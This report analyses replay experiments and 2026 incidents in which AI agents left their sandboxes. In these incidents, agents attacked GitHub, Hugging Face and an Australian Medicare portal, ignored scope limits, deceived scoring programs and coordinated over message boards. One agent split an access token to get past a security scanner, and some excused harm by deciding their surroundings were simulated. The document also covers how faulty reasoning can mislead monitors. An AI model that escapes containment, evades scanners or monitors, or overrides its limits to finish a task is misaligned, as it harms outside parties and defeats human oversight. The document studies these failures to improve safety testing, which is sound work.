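AISI reached a similar conclusion about its own incident with Mythos 5. TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5 attacca GitHub durante un test di sicurezza* reports the institute's warning that faulty reasoning can make dangerous operations look harmless, which undermines safety measures that rely on reading that reasoning. The warning also applies to OpenAI, which now relies heavily on monitoring its models' reasoning. OpenAI found that its agents wrote very openly in their reasoning about trying to deceive the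 scoring program, which makes them easier to catch than Mythos 5 was. A monitor that works well on those agents may do much worse on a model whose reasoning wrongly concludes that its actions are harmless.

### Editing what Opus 4.7 saw

Anthropic edited the record in three separate ways to find out what would have stopped Opus 4.7 from attacking the real company. It added either a domain registration showing that the company had existed for years, a notice on the company's system that access was not permitted, or a forceful instruction from the operator prohibiting access.

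| What Anthropic added | Only read pages or data | Tried to change data, bypass a login or scan | Any action against the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48% | 21% | 69% |
| Registration record of a real business | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| Notice that access is not permitted | 21% | 2% | 23% |
| Operator's prohibition | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are consistent with 48 re-runs per condition, with action against the company in 33, 32, 11 and 0 of them. If so, the registration record changed the count by only one run, which could easily be chance. The effect of the notice is far too large to be chance. There were no cases under the operator's prohibition, but with only 48 re-runs the true rate could still be as high as about 6%.

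Opus 4.7 already thought the company was real, so more proof of that made no difference. Its behaviour depended on whether it thought it had permission, but in re-runs of key moments it questioned ownership or authorisation in its reasoning only 1.5% of the time. These results support Anthropic's new rule that testers should state the scope in every prompt. They also suggest that customers could tell an agent which systems it may not touch, instead of expecting it to infer this from the systems being real. The notice is a weaker safeguard, because nearly a quarter of re-runs still involved some action against the company, though this was mostly harmless reading.

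### What it took to stop Mythos 5

Anthropic tried the same approach on Mythos 5 at two points, when the model was exploring what it could reach and when it was about to commit to the malicious package. Anthropic edited the command results to include evidence, such as security certificate details, that made the internet look more real or more obviously fake.

At the later point, the model said its target might be real in about 88% of re-runs when it saw evidence that the internet was real, up from about 11%. The evidence had no clear effect on how often the model kept taking actions outside its sandbox. It did so in about 45% of re-runs at the later point, whichever evidence it saw, and in 74% to 89% at the earlier point.

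After these re-runs, Anthropic also asked the model whether its actions might affect real people or systems. It acknowledged that they might in 10% of cases with the original evidence, 17% with signs of a real system and 3% with signs of a fake one. Anthropic reads this as growing awareness of possible harm, but the difference between 10% and 17% is within the margin of error. The model seldom acknowledged that its actions might affect anyone, even though the previous result shows that it could say a system might be real.

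Mythos 5 gave up its planned route only when Anthropic added a line to the command results stating that the host was live on the public internet and was not a replica. With that line added, it never uploaded the package by that route, though in 22% of re-runs it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead. This offers limited reassurance, because real systems do not state that they are real, and an agent in use has to infer this from the sort of evidence that Mythos 5 disregarded.

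AISI's result is worse. According to TecnoAndroid, the rate of attacks did not fall at all when the institute explicitly told the model that there was a real person on the other side. The model sometimes acknowledged that an action would be harmful and took it anyway. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic also considers the model's conduct in AISI's test severe.

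The two findings may be compatible, since Anthropic's notice was about a computer and AISI's was about a person, and the models were at different stages of different tasks. A model could know that a maintainer is real and still think it is allowed to send him code. But until somebody tries both notices on both records, it would be unwise to assume that Mythos 5 stops whenever it learns the truth.

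The timing of a reminder also had a large effect. Anthropic inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of re-runs when this reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% when there was one further turn in between, and in 40% after three turns. It never stopped without the reminder. Anthropic calls this effect momentum and found the same pattern in the other two incidents it replayed.

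This seems at odds with OpenAI's hundredfold reduction, which relied partly on a system prompt that the models read at the start of a long run. A likely explanation is that OpenAI's models had the instruction before they began to go out of scope, while Mythos 5 received its reminder in the middle of an attack. OpenAI's harness may also do more than its prompt to keep a model within scope. Either way, a harness that repeats the scope before each risky action would probably be safer than one that states it once.

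### A way to give up

When Anthropic replaced the real company's name with a fictional one, the internal research model's rate of stopping within ten actions fell from 5.5% to zero. Anthropic also wrote the beginning of the model's reasoning for it. The model always stopped when this text asserted that the situation was real and never stopped when the text asserted that it was simulated. A neutral text produced a rate of 14%. Inserting any text may change a model's behaviour a little, so the other two results should be compared with 14% rather than 5.5%.

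In a simpler change, Anthropic edited the instructions so that the model could end the task without penalty if it gave a valid reason for thinking that the environment had failed. When Anthropic replayed the incident from the moment the model's target went down, the model abandoned the task within four turns every time. When the replay began later, at the point where the model was debating whether the internet was real, it abandoned the task within ten turns in 40% of re-runs.

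This is one of the most useful results in the set, because giving the model a way to give up takes testers almost no effort and does not hide what the model can do. It worked much better before the model had started looking for other targets. The early Opus 4.6 might also have stopped if its own command for giving up had worked.

Evidence alone had less effect. When Anthropic replayed the research model's debate and showed it only unambiguous signs that the internet was real, the model attacked none of the real targets but then always went looking for simulated ones. A model in that position still has a task it can't complete. Anthropic has not reported what happens if the model gets both clear evidence and a way to give up, although the combination could well work better than either alone.

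### Newer models on old records

Anthropic also gave the records to models that had not been involved, to see whether they would behave better. At each decision point, it sampled a single turn and counted how often the model held back.

| Model sampled | On Mythos 5's record | On the research model's record | On Opus 4.7's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model that produced the record | About 23% | Near 0% | About 17% |
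| Opus 5 | 100% | Near 0% | About 48% |
| Mythos 5.1 | About 85% | About 75% | About 82% |

Mythos 5.1 did consistently better than the original models. Opus 5 ranged from perfect on one record to as bad as the original model on another, and it would have looked like the safest model on Mythos 5's record alone. Three records are therefore too few to rank the models.

The comparison also favours the substituted models. Anthropic found these records by searching for harm, so each one shows the original model in a situation where it did badly. Another model might do badly in different situations, which would appear only in its own records. It may also be easier for a model to abandon a plan it did not make. Anthropic acknowledges that one turn sampled from another model's record does not reliably show how the new model would act, and it built simulations that start from scratch to test that.

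Holding back for one turn is a low standard. When Anthropic sampled several turns from the point where the research model had recognised a real company, Mythos 5.1 stopped in about 14% of re-runs, the highest rate of any model Anthropic tried.

### Tests by the developers themselves

Nearly all these results come from the companies whose models and safeguards were at fault. Anthropic's deserve more trust than OpenAI's because Anthropic published embarrassing results, including the 1% and the 7%. It also gave the number of actions and the wording of several edits. OpenAI reported only results that favoured it and gave few numbers. Anthropic used language models to classify most of the outcomes and could not check them all by hand, so it has more confidence in differences between conditions than in any single rate. That seems right for Opus 4.7, where a grading error is unlikely to explain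 a fall from 69% to 23%.

A replay can't be more reliable than the records it uses, and METR found that OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs. An investigator would therefore want to verify the company's records before testing a safeguard on them.

Outside reviewers have had limited means to check such claims. Jurkovic and colleagues based their review of Anthropic's August risk report on that document alone, and Anthropic could have redacted their review or vetoed its publication, though it did neither. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR wants independent investigations to establish, among other things, which safeguards were active, whether the planned countermeasures address the causes, and whether the agent would have done something worse under different circumstances. An investigator would need access to the model to answer the last question by replaying the incident.

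Anthropic has published the full Mythos 5 record, so outsiders can run classifiers and monitors on it without Anthropic's help. This would be a good way to test whether the same reasoning also misleads monitors from other companies. Replaying the agent's decisions is harder because it requires Mythos 5 in a similar configuration.

### A factorial experiment

Each of these replays starts from an incident in which every dangerous condition was present, and usually removes one. The replays cannot show how much the same change would matter under other combinations of those conditions. A *factorial experiment* would show this, because it tests every combination.

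Suppose that researchers vary only the production safeguards and whether the task has a solution, and find these invented rates of agents trying to break into outside systems:

| | Task has a solution | Task has no solution |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Safeguards off | 1% | 20% |

A replay of an incident starts with reduced safeguards and a task that has no solution. Restoring the safeguards cuts the rate from 20% to 0.5%, a 40-fold reduction. On tasks that have a solution, the same safeguards cut it only tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%. Most customers' tasks have a solution, so a company that advertised the 40-fold reduction would be exaggerating the benefit to most of its customers.

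The safeguards lower the incident rate by 19.5 percentage points on impossible tasks and by 0.9 points on possible ones. The difference between these effects, 18.6 points, is the *interaction*. It is nearly as large as the whole incident rate, so the danger comes mostly from the combination of the two conditions. If their effects simply added up, the joint rate would be about 1.4%.

The experiment on the 2026 incidents would need to vary at least four factors: safeguards, tools, containment and whether the task has a solution. With two settings for each, there would be 16 combinations. If researchers ran each combination 100 times, they could compare 800 runs with safeguards against 800 without, and use the same 1,600 runs to compare the settings of each other factor. Changing one factor at a time from a common starting point would take five set-ups. Dividing 1,600 runs among them would leave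 only 320 for each, and the results wouldn't show how the factors interact.

Large effects would take few runs to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference between rates of 20% and 0.5%, researchers need about 35 runs per condition, compared with about 2,900 for the difference between 0.5% and 0.1%. Small rates matter most for products, so researchers would learn more about dangerous combinations than about ordinary use from an experiment they could afford. At Irregular, a single run took 10 to 34 hours, so even 1,600 runs would be expensive.

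In a sealed environment an agent can't harm outsiders, so researchers should count attempts as well as successes. They could vary containment safely by putting one sandbox inside another, sealed one, and opening or closing a path out of the inner one. They should use pairs of tasks that differ only in whether a solution exists, because OpenAI's 198 unsolved tasks were probably harder in other ways too. Working time would be a sensible fifth factor in the experiment, since agents strayed more the longer they worked.

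If agents can communicate, researchers should also count each group as one run. One persuasive message on a shared message board could decide the result for a thousand agents, so their results are not independent. OpenAI's description of its new evaluation does not mention a message board, although one brought many agents into the attack on Hugging Face. Testing agents both alone and in groups would show whether product safeguards still work when other agents encourage the model to ignore them.

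Models' suspicion that they are being tested is harder to control. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. An impossible task combined with an open path out may look like a test. The experiment will underestimate the danger of that combination if models behave better because they suspect a test, and overestimate it if they behave worse because they conclude that nothing is real. Researchers can compare how often the models mention a test in each of the 16 combinations, but a model may suspect one without writing it down.

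## Which findings hold outside the test

A replay can show which condition mattered in one incident, but customers need to know whether the same thing could happen where they use the model. The answer can differ for each finding from an incident. OpenAI's agents exchanged messages through a particular package service, which matters little to a customer who doesn't have that service. They also kept working on tasks they could not complete, and any agent may encounter such a task.

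### Carrying a finding to another setting

Aid agencies have the same problem. In *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012), the philosopher Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie discuss a nutrition programme in Tamil Nadu, India, that gave young children extra food and taught their mothers how to feed them. Malnutrition fell. A programme in Bangladesh copied the approach and achieved little. One explanation is that in many Bangladeshi households men did the shopping and mothers-in-law shared out the food, so the lessons went to people who could not act on them. Cartwright and Hardie use the term *support factors* for whatever else a cause needs to work, like the other slices of Rothman's pie. A study in Tamil Nadu alone could easily miss the mother's control of food, because it would be noticeable only where it was missing.

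Studying the new setting as closely as the old one would show whether a finding holds there, but it would also make the old study unnecessary. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the *extrapolator's circle* in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). He proposes tracing the mechanism step by step where researchers can study it, then comparing the two settings only at the steps where they are likely to differ. For example, aflatoxin, a poison that moulds produce, causes liver cancer far more readily in rats than in mice. Toxicologists can compare how rat, mouse and human livers process the poison to judge which animal is the better guide to its effects on people, without deliberately exposing anyone to it.

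The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim gave the problem a mathematical form in papers from 2011 onwards, under the name *transportability*. A researcher draws a diagram of what causes what and marks every point where the two settings might differ. From the diagram one can work out whether the old result carries over and what has to be measured again. In the simplest case, two cities differ only in the ages of their people. The researcher takes the effect found at each age in the first city and weights it by the ages in the second. With kinds of task in place of ages, the formula for an agent that may stray is

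P(stray, in use) = sum over kinds of task of P(stray | kind of task, in tests) × P(kind of task, in use)

A behaviour found in a test can also occur in customers' use, but at a different rate if the mix of tasks differs. Suppose an agent strays on 10% of impossible tasks and 0.1% of possible ones. In a test where 22% of the tasks are impossible, it strays in about 2.3% of runs. If only 1% of customers' tasks are impossible, it strays in about 0.2% of theirs, roughly 11 times less often.

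The calculation works only if an impossible task has the same effect in both settings, and production safeguards could change that effect. It also requires knowing what share of tasks in actual use are impossible, which nobody has published. AI incident databases are little help. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that reporting to them is voluntary and that they usually omit sensitive material such as an agent's written reasoning, so they seldom contain what an investigator needs to identify a cause. They also leave out sessions where nothing went wrong.

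### A procedure for sorting findings

These ideas suggest a procedure that works even without good numbers:

1. State the finding narrowly: which model did what, on which task.
2. Name the mechanism that probably produced it.
3. List the conditions that the mechanism needs.
4. Find out how often those conditions occur where people use the model.
5. Pick the condition most likely to be peculiar to the test, and look for the same behaviour without it.
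6. Say what result would change the verdict.

A finding is *general* if the behaviour occurs without the test's unusual condition and needs only conditions that are common in use. It is *conditional* if the behaviour needs something that only some users have. It is an *artefact of the setting* if the behaviour depends on features of the test that are absent where people use the product. A finding can be general even if the behaviour is rare or some models don't show it.

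### Impossible tasks without hacking

In July, when OpenAI's agents could not solve hacking tasks, they looked for ways around the limits of their environment. They probably did this because training rewards finishing a task more reliably than it rewards giving up. The behavior requires a blocked task, enough time, and something within reach to try. It may also depend on the task being a hacking exercise, since an agent told to break into one computer may simply go on to the next.

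OpenAI's training runs in May lacked that condition. The agent that tried to get online through the package service on 8 May was only filling in a spreadsheet, and OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible.

In a separate experiment, agents had internet access through a service that OpenAI controlled. On 13 May, one agent could not find a protein database file in public sources. It guessed that the exercise came from Hugging Face. Without having to escape containment, it then tried to get the file by misusing an access token that a user of the site had accidentally exposed.

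OpenAI's training also rewarded agents for exploiting weaknesses in their environments during two even more ordinary tasks. In one, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular update time on a practice social media site, but the site had no control for setting the time. The agent discovered that its browser ran with full administrator rights, used them to take over the machine, and changed the time directly. In the other, an agent had to recreate a hidden software library by testing how it responded to inputs. The agent instead found a flaw that exposed the library and copied the code.

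Hacking instructions are not necessary for this behaviour. The runs don't show what would happen in a product, because the agents lacked production safeguards. The agents also all came from one company. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, gives figures from another. On coding problems with no solution, that model cheated 37.5% of the time, and 20% of the time when the prompt told it not to. Opus 4.6 cheated 45% of the time without the instruction and 37.5% with it. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer's windows and menus, the same kind of instruction cut Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6 cheated more often with the instruction than without it. Cheating on a coding problem is far milder than breaking into a company, but it does show that agents from a second developer often respond to an impossible task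 by ignoring its limits.

### What Anthropic's simulations add

Anthropic built three simulated scenarios to find out how widely its models share the behaviour seen in the incidents. In all three, the automated auditor, itself an AI model, simulates the environment. The first scenario is the capture-the-flag task with no permitted solution. The second is unrelated to security and gives the agent software engineering, data or system administration work that it cannot finish without crossing the boundary of its sandbox. The third is a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face, with exploits made deliberately easy so that it measures willingness more than skill.

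| Model | Severe harm in capture-the-flag | Tried to cross the sandbox boundary | Attacked simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 variant trained to cheat | Not reported | Not reported | 38% |

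The sandbox results are the most useful for customers because the test tasks resemble their work. Seven of the eight production models tried to cross the sandbox boundary at least sometimes. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the most likely to do so, but Sonnet 4.6 ranks higher in Anthropic's own chart.

The correlation between the eight models' rankings in the two scenarios is exactly zero. Mythos 5.1, for example, never tried to leave its sandbox during ordinary work but did severe harm in a third of the hacking exercises. Eight models are too few to prove that the two tendencies are unrelated, but the result is a reason not to use a single score for how readily a model misbehaves.

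In the Hugging Face scenario, only the variant trained to cheat carried out the attack, which suggests that training matters. It attacked in 38% of runs, with a margin of error from about 26% to 52%, which is consistent with about 50 runs. If each production model was also run about 50 times, its true attack rate could be as high as about 6% and still produce no attacks.

Another comparison comes closer to a controlled experiment. Anthropic took a version of Mythos 5 from partway through its training and continued training it with more tasks that teach appropriate boundaries. It then scored how badly models bent their reasoning to suit the task, from 1 (best) to 10. The version with the extra tasks averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5 and 5.2 for their common starting point. Persistence therefore appears across tasks and developers, but its strength depends a good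 deal on choices developers make in training.

### Models that are right about the simulation

Whenever a Claude model did severe harm in the capture-the-flag scenario, it had treated at least part of the situation as fake. In 76% of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as a simulation. In the other 24%, it treated the systems as real but the people as bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

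A model that would never attack a real company might attack one it believes is fake, because nobody would get hurt. If so, the 82% figure is largely an artefact of the test. Anthropic concedes that the auditor may reveal that the scenario is simulated, for instance because an AI model writes the messages that are supposed to come from people.

The real incidents count against this innocent reading. Mythos 5 and the internal research model also concluded that they were in a simulation, although they were on the open internet. When Anthropic replayed the research model's deliberation, the model reached that conclusion 75% of the time. Other models did harm without this belief. The early Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated, but took the strangers' machines for part of the exercise. Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but assumed it had permission. All four models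 continued their attacks.

Mythos 5 did no severe harm in any run where it stated that both the systems and the people were real. That belief may not be what prevented harm, however, because a strong drive to finish the task could lead a model both to cause harm and to excuse it by believing that its surroundings are not real. Convincing such a model that its surroundings are real might then only lead it to a different excuse. Anthropic's replays give mixed evidence. Signs of a real internet changed what Mythos 5 wrote more than what it did, but a plain statement that the host was real stopped the upload.

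The belief that an environment is not real may come from training. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified a reckless, dishonest or destructive action on the grounds that the website or application it was using was not real. In one episode, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway. Anthropic thinks its models may lean towards this conclusion whenever they are unsure, because so many of their training environments are simulations.

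A model could reason correctly from its training experience and still be wrong. If 999 of every 1,000 environments it has met were simulated, and it now sees evidence 100 times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, the odds that its surroundings are real are 100 to 999, or about a 9% chance. When customers use an agent, nearly all the systems it touches are real, so the same evidence should make it almost certain that its surroundings are real. A model that relies on its training experience in a customer's network makes the same mistake as an analyst who applies a test's attack rate to a product.

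A 9% chance would also be ample reason not to publish malware. In one exchange, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered it to 1 or 2% when asked why it was going ahead. When it admitted some possibility of harm and had to explain why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time.

The belief also complicates the transport formula because a model's belief about its surroundings depends partly on the setting, whereas age is a fixed background feature. An analyst would need to know how often models in use come to believe they are in a simulation, and nobody has measured that. Customers who let agents work in practice copies of their systems, or who mix practice and real systems on one network, probably face more risk than other customers.

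### Cases that look like ordinary use

On 18 June an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. Early coverage reads as if the agent was in ordinary use. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* describes an agent that was researching public spending on medicine online and found a way around the portal's refusals to give it some information.

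OpenAI said the breaches occurred while it was evaluating an unreleased model, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* adds that the agent lacked the safeguards of public models, and that OpenAI found the incident by searching back through billions of evaluation and training runs. Because those safeguards were absent, the case is not evidence that they fail in production.

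The Medicare incident is still better evidence than ExploitGym of how the agent might behave for customers, because nobody had asked it to attack anything and looking up statistics is a common request. The agent read internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no sign that it had reached personal records. Ministers at first described its visits to three other government sites as normal, but according to Information Age's later timeline, it tried and failed to get non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, before it turned to Medicare.

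OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving misaligned agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. This makes the Medicare incident look less like an isolated case, but we can't tell how many of the incidents began with ordinary work without knowing what tasks the agents were given.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) comes closer to real-world operation. It describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods, which OpenAI let some of its staff use. The company paused access after the model behaved in ways that earlier tests had not caught. The main example, however, comes from an internal evaluation in which the model was trying to speed up the training of a small language model. Its instructions were to report only on Slack, the company's chat service, but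 the public benchmark's rules were to submit results on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then posted its result on GitHub. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it and built on it, so the disclosure was permanent.

In another case, the same model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked its command because it contained an access token. The model then split the token in two, disguised the halves and reassembled them when the command ran. It openly stated that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

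The blogger TheZvi argues in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* that such a model is fundamentally misaligned, because it gets around restrictions to finish a task even when the user obviously would not want that. On this view, better monitoring and better memory for instructions reduce the number of incidents without fixing the misalignment. OpenAI did find that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and that training them to remember helped. Forgetting could explain some violations, but not the split token, since the model knew what the scanner was for.

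METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is the largest collection of cases. It lists 44 incidents in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions, and leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. METR took 18 from its own capability tests, 24 from public documents and 2 from companies that reported them anonymously. It believes that most of the 24 happened in real use, so probably between 13 and 26 of the 44 did. In 25 incidents the agent both overstepped its task and deceived someone, and in 5 it took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence.

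The list confirms that overreach happens outside tests, but its proportions mean little. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, which more likely reflects how much Anthropic publishes than how badly its models behave.

### A safeguard that was off for eleven months

Testers switch classifiers off on purpose, but safeguards can also be reduced outside tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors chat with and rate its models. About 50,000 people had access, and most could hold open-ended conversations.

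A single setting, meant for internal use only, had turned off both the blocking and the logging. The logs would have been the easiest way to notice that the blocking was off, so the same setting also made the failure harder to detect. Anthropic did not consider these platforms in the risk report it published in February 2026, while the gap was open. An analyst who asked at the time how often people used the models without these classifiers would have got the wrong answer, and by April the uncounted exchanges had reached about 133 million.

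Anthropic later had a model read every message that people had sent. The model flagged 1,197 conversations, and all but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate attempts to find weaknesses. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This good outcome is stronger evidence of how the contractors behaved than of how well the safeguard worked. Anthropic concluded that it was now more likely to have other gaps of this kind that it didn't know about.

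This case supports a finding about organisations, but it is not a small version of the Hugging Face attack, because the contractors chatted with a model and had no agents that could break into anything. OpenAI relied on its network boundary, Irregular on a connection it believed was closed, AISI on the model's own restraint, and Anthropic on a classifier that was not running. The same kind of failure can occur at companies that deploy agents, because it needs only a complicated system and people who each see part of it.

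### Messages between agents

Improvised communication needs more specific conditions, namely several agents, a place where they can all write, and a reason to cooperate. In July the agents had an unusually strong reason. METR found that those with impossible tasks shared the goal of deceiving the same scoring program, and that agents with identical tasks formed teams. One agent became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active.

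The May notes show that agents can start communicating without a hacking task, and AISI's agents did something similar on GitHub. The Claude models at Irregular each worked alone. During the Opus 4.7 attacks, the model found user accounts that Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left behind, but it did not try to contact anyone. A message board is not enough to cause an attack. In Anthropic's Hugging Face scenario, agents could find notes from others explaining how to carry out the attack, but no production model carried it out.

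Agents that serve different customers rarely share a goal or a place to write. When a company sets 50 agents to work on one codebase, they share a deadline to meet and a repository to write to, so the company's situation is much closer to OpenAI's.

OpenAI thinks the habit came from training with an official tool for collaboration between agents. If so, models without such training should improvise less. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has proposed removing part of the training data, training again, and seeing whether the behaviour disappears. This experiment could test OpenAI's explanation.

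### Attack rates and the false prompt

The attack rate is the finding least likely to hold outside the test, though it is the one people most want to apply there. Mythos 5 did severe harm in 82% of Anthropic's simulated exercises. That is about 19,000 times the incident rate in Anthropic's first review of its real exercises, where 1 run in 23,501 led to an incident. Much of the gap probably comes from the auditor, which provoked the models and always gave them an impossible task.

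AISI's rate of 10 in 122 runs, reported in AAP's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*, looks more reliable, although sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 14%. But GPT-5.6 Sol accounts for only one of the 10 runs, so Mythos 5 must account for the other nine. If AISI divided its runs evenly among the seven models it tested, the 8% average would not describe any of them, because Mythos 5 would have misbehaved in about half of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in about 6%, and the other five models in none.

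The effect of the false statement in Irregular's prompts that there was no internet access is harder to judge. The statement gives a model a reason to assume that any website it reaches is a copy. Yet Opus 4.7 and the early Opus 4.6 read the same kind of statement and did not conclude that they were in a simulation, so it was not enough on its own to produce that belief. The harm did not depend on it either, since Mythos 5 attacked real people at AISI, where agents knew they had internet access. The statement may still have contributed, and Anthropic could find out by deleting it and replaying the runs from the start.

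Few customers tell an online agent that it is offline. A more likely mistake is telling an agent that it is working on a test copy of a database when it is connected to the real one. This could have a similar effect, but nobody has reported testing it.

### The verdicts

| Finding | Verdict | Reason | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with impossible tasks look for ways around their limits | General | Appears in spreadsheet, coding and research tasks and at two developers; blocked tasks are common in ordinary work | Models from several developers reliably giving up in long everyday tasks |
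| Organisations rely on one barrier without realising it | General | Happened in three test environments and on Anthropic's contractor platforms; does not depend on the model | Regular outside checks finding that other barriers would have held |
| Agents break into outside systems during ordinary tasks | Conditional | The Medicare agent did so, but without production safeguards | Similar break-ins by released products, or none in a large sample of runs without safeguards |
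| Agents improvise ways to communicate | Conditional | Needs several agents, a shared place to write and a common goal; training probably contributes | Agents with unrelated goals doing it, or large teams on shared code never doing it |
| Models excuse harm by deciding that their surroundings are simulated | Conditional | Happened on the real internet too, but mainly in two models and amid mixed signals | Frequent cases among customers, or harm continuing at the same rate when models accept that everything is real |
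| Mythos 5.1 stays inside its sandbox | Conditional | True of ordinary work in simulation; the same model did severe harm in a third of the hacking exercises | The same result in real environments and over much longer runs |
| Agents attack in 8% or 82% of runs | Artefact | The rate depends on the mix of models, the task, the auditor and whether there is a way out | Similar rates in several independent settings, including use |
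| A false statement that there is no internet leads models to treat real systems as simulated | Artefact, provisionally | Customers rarely make this statement, and two of the four models that read it did not draw that conclusion | A replay without the sentence, or similar effects from mistakes that customers do make |
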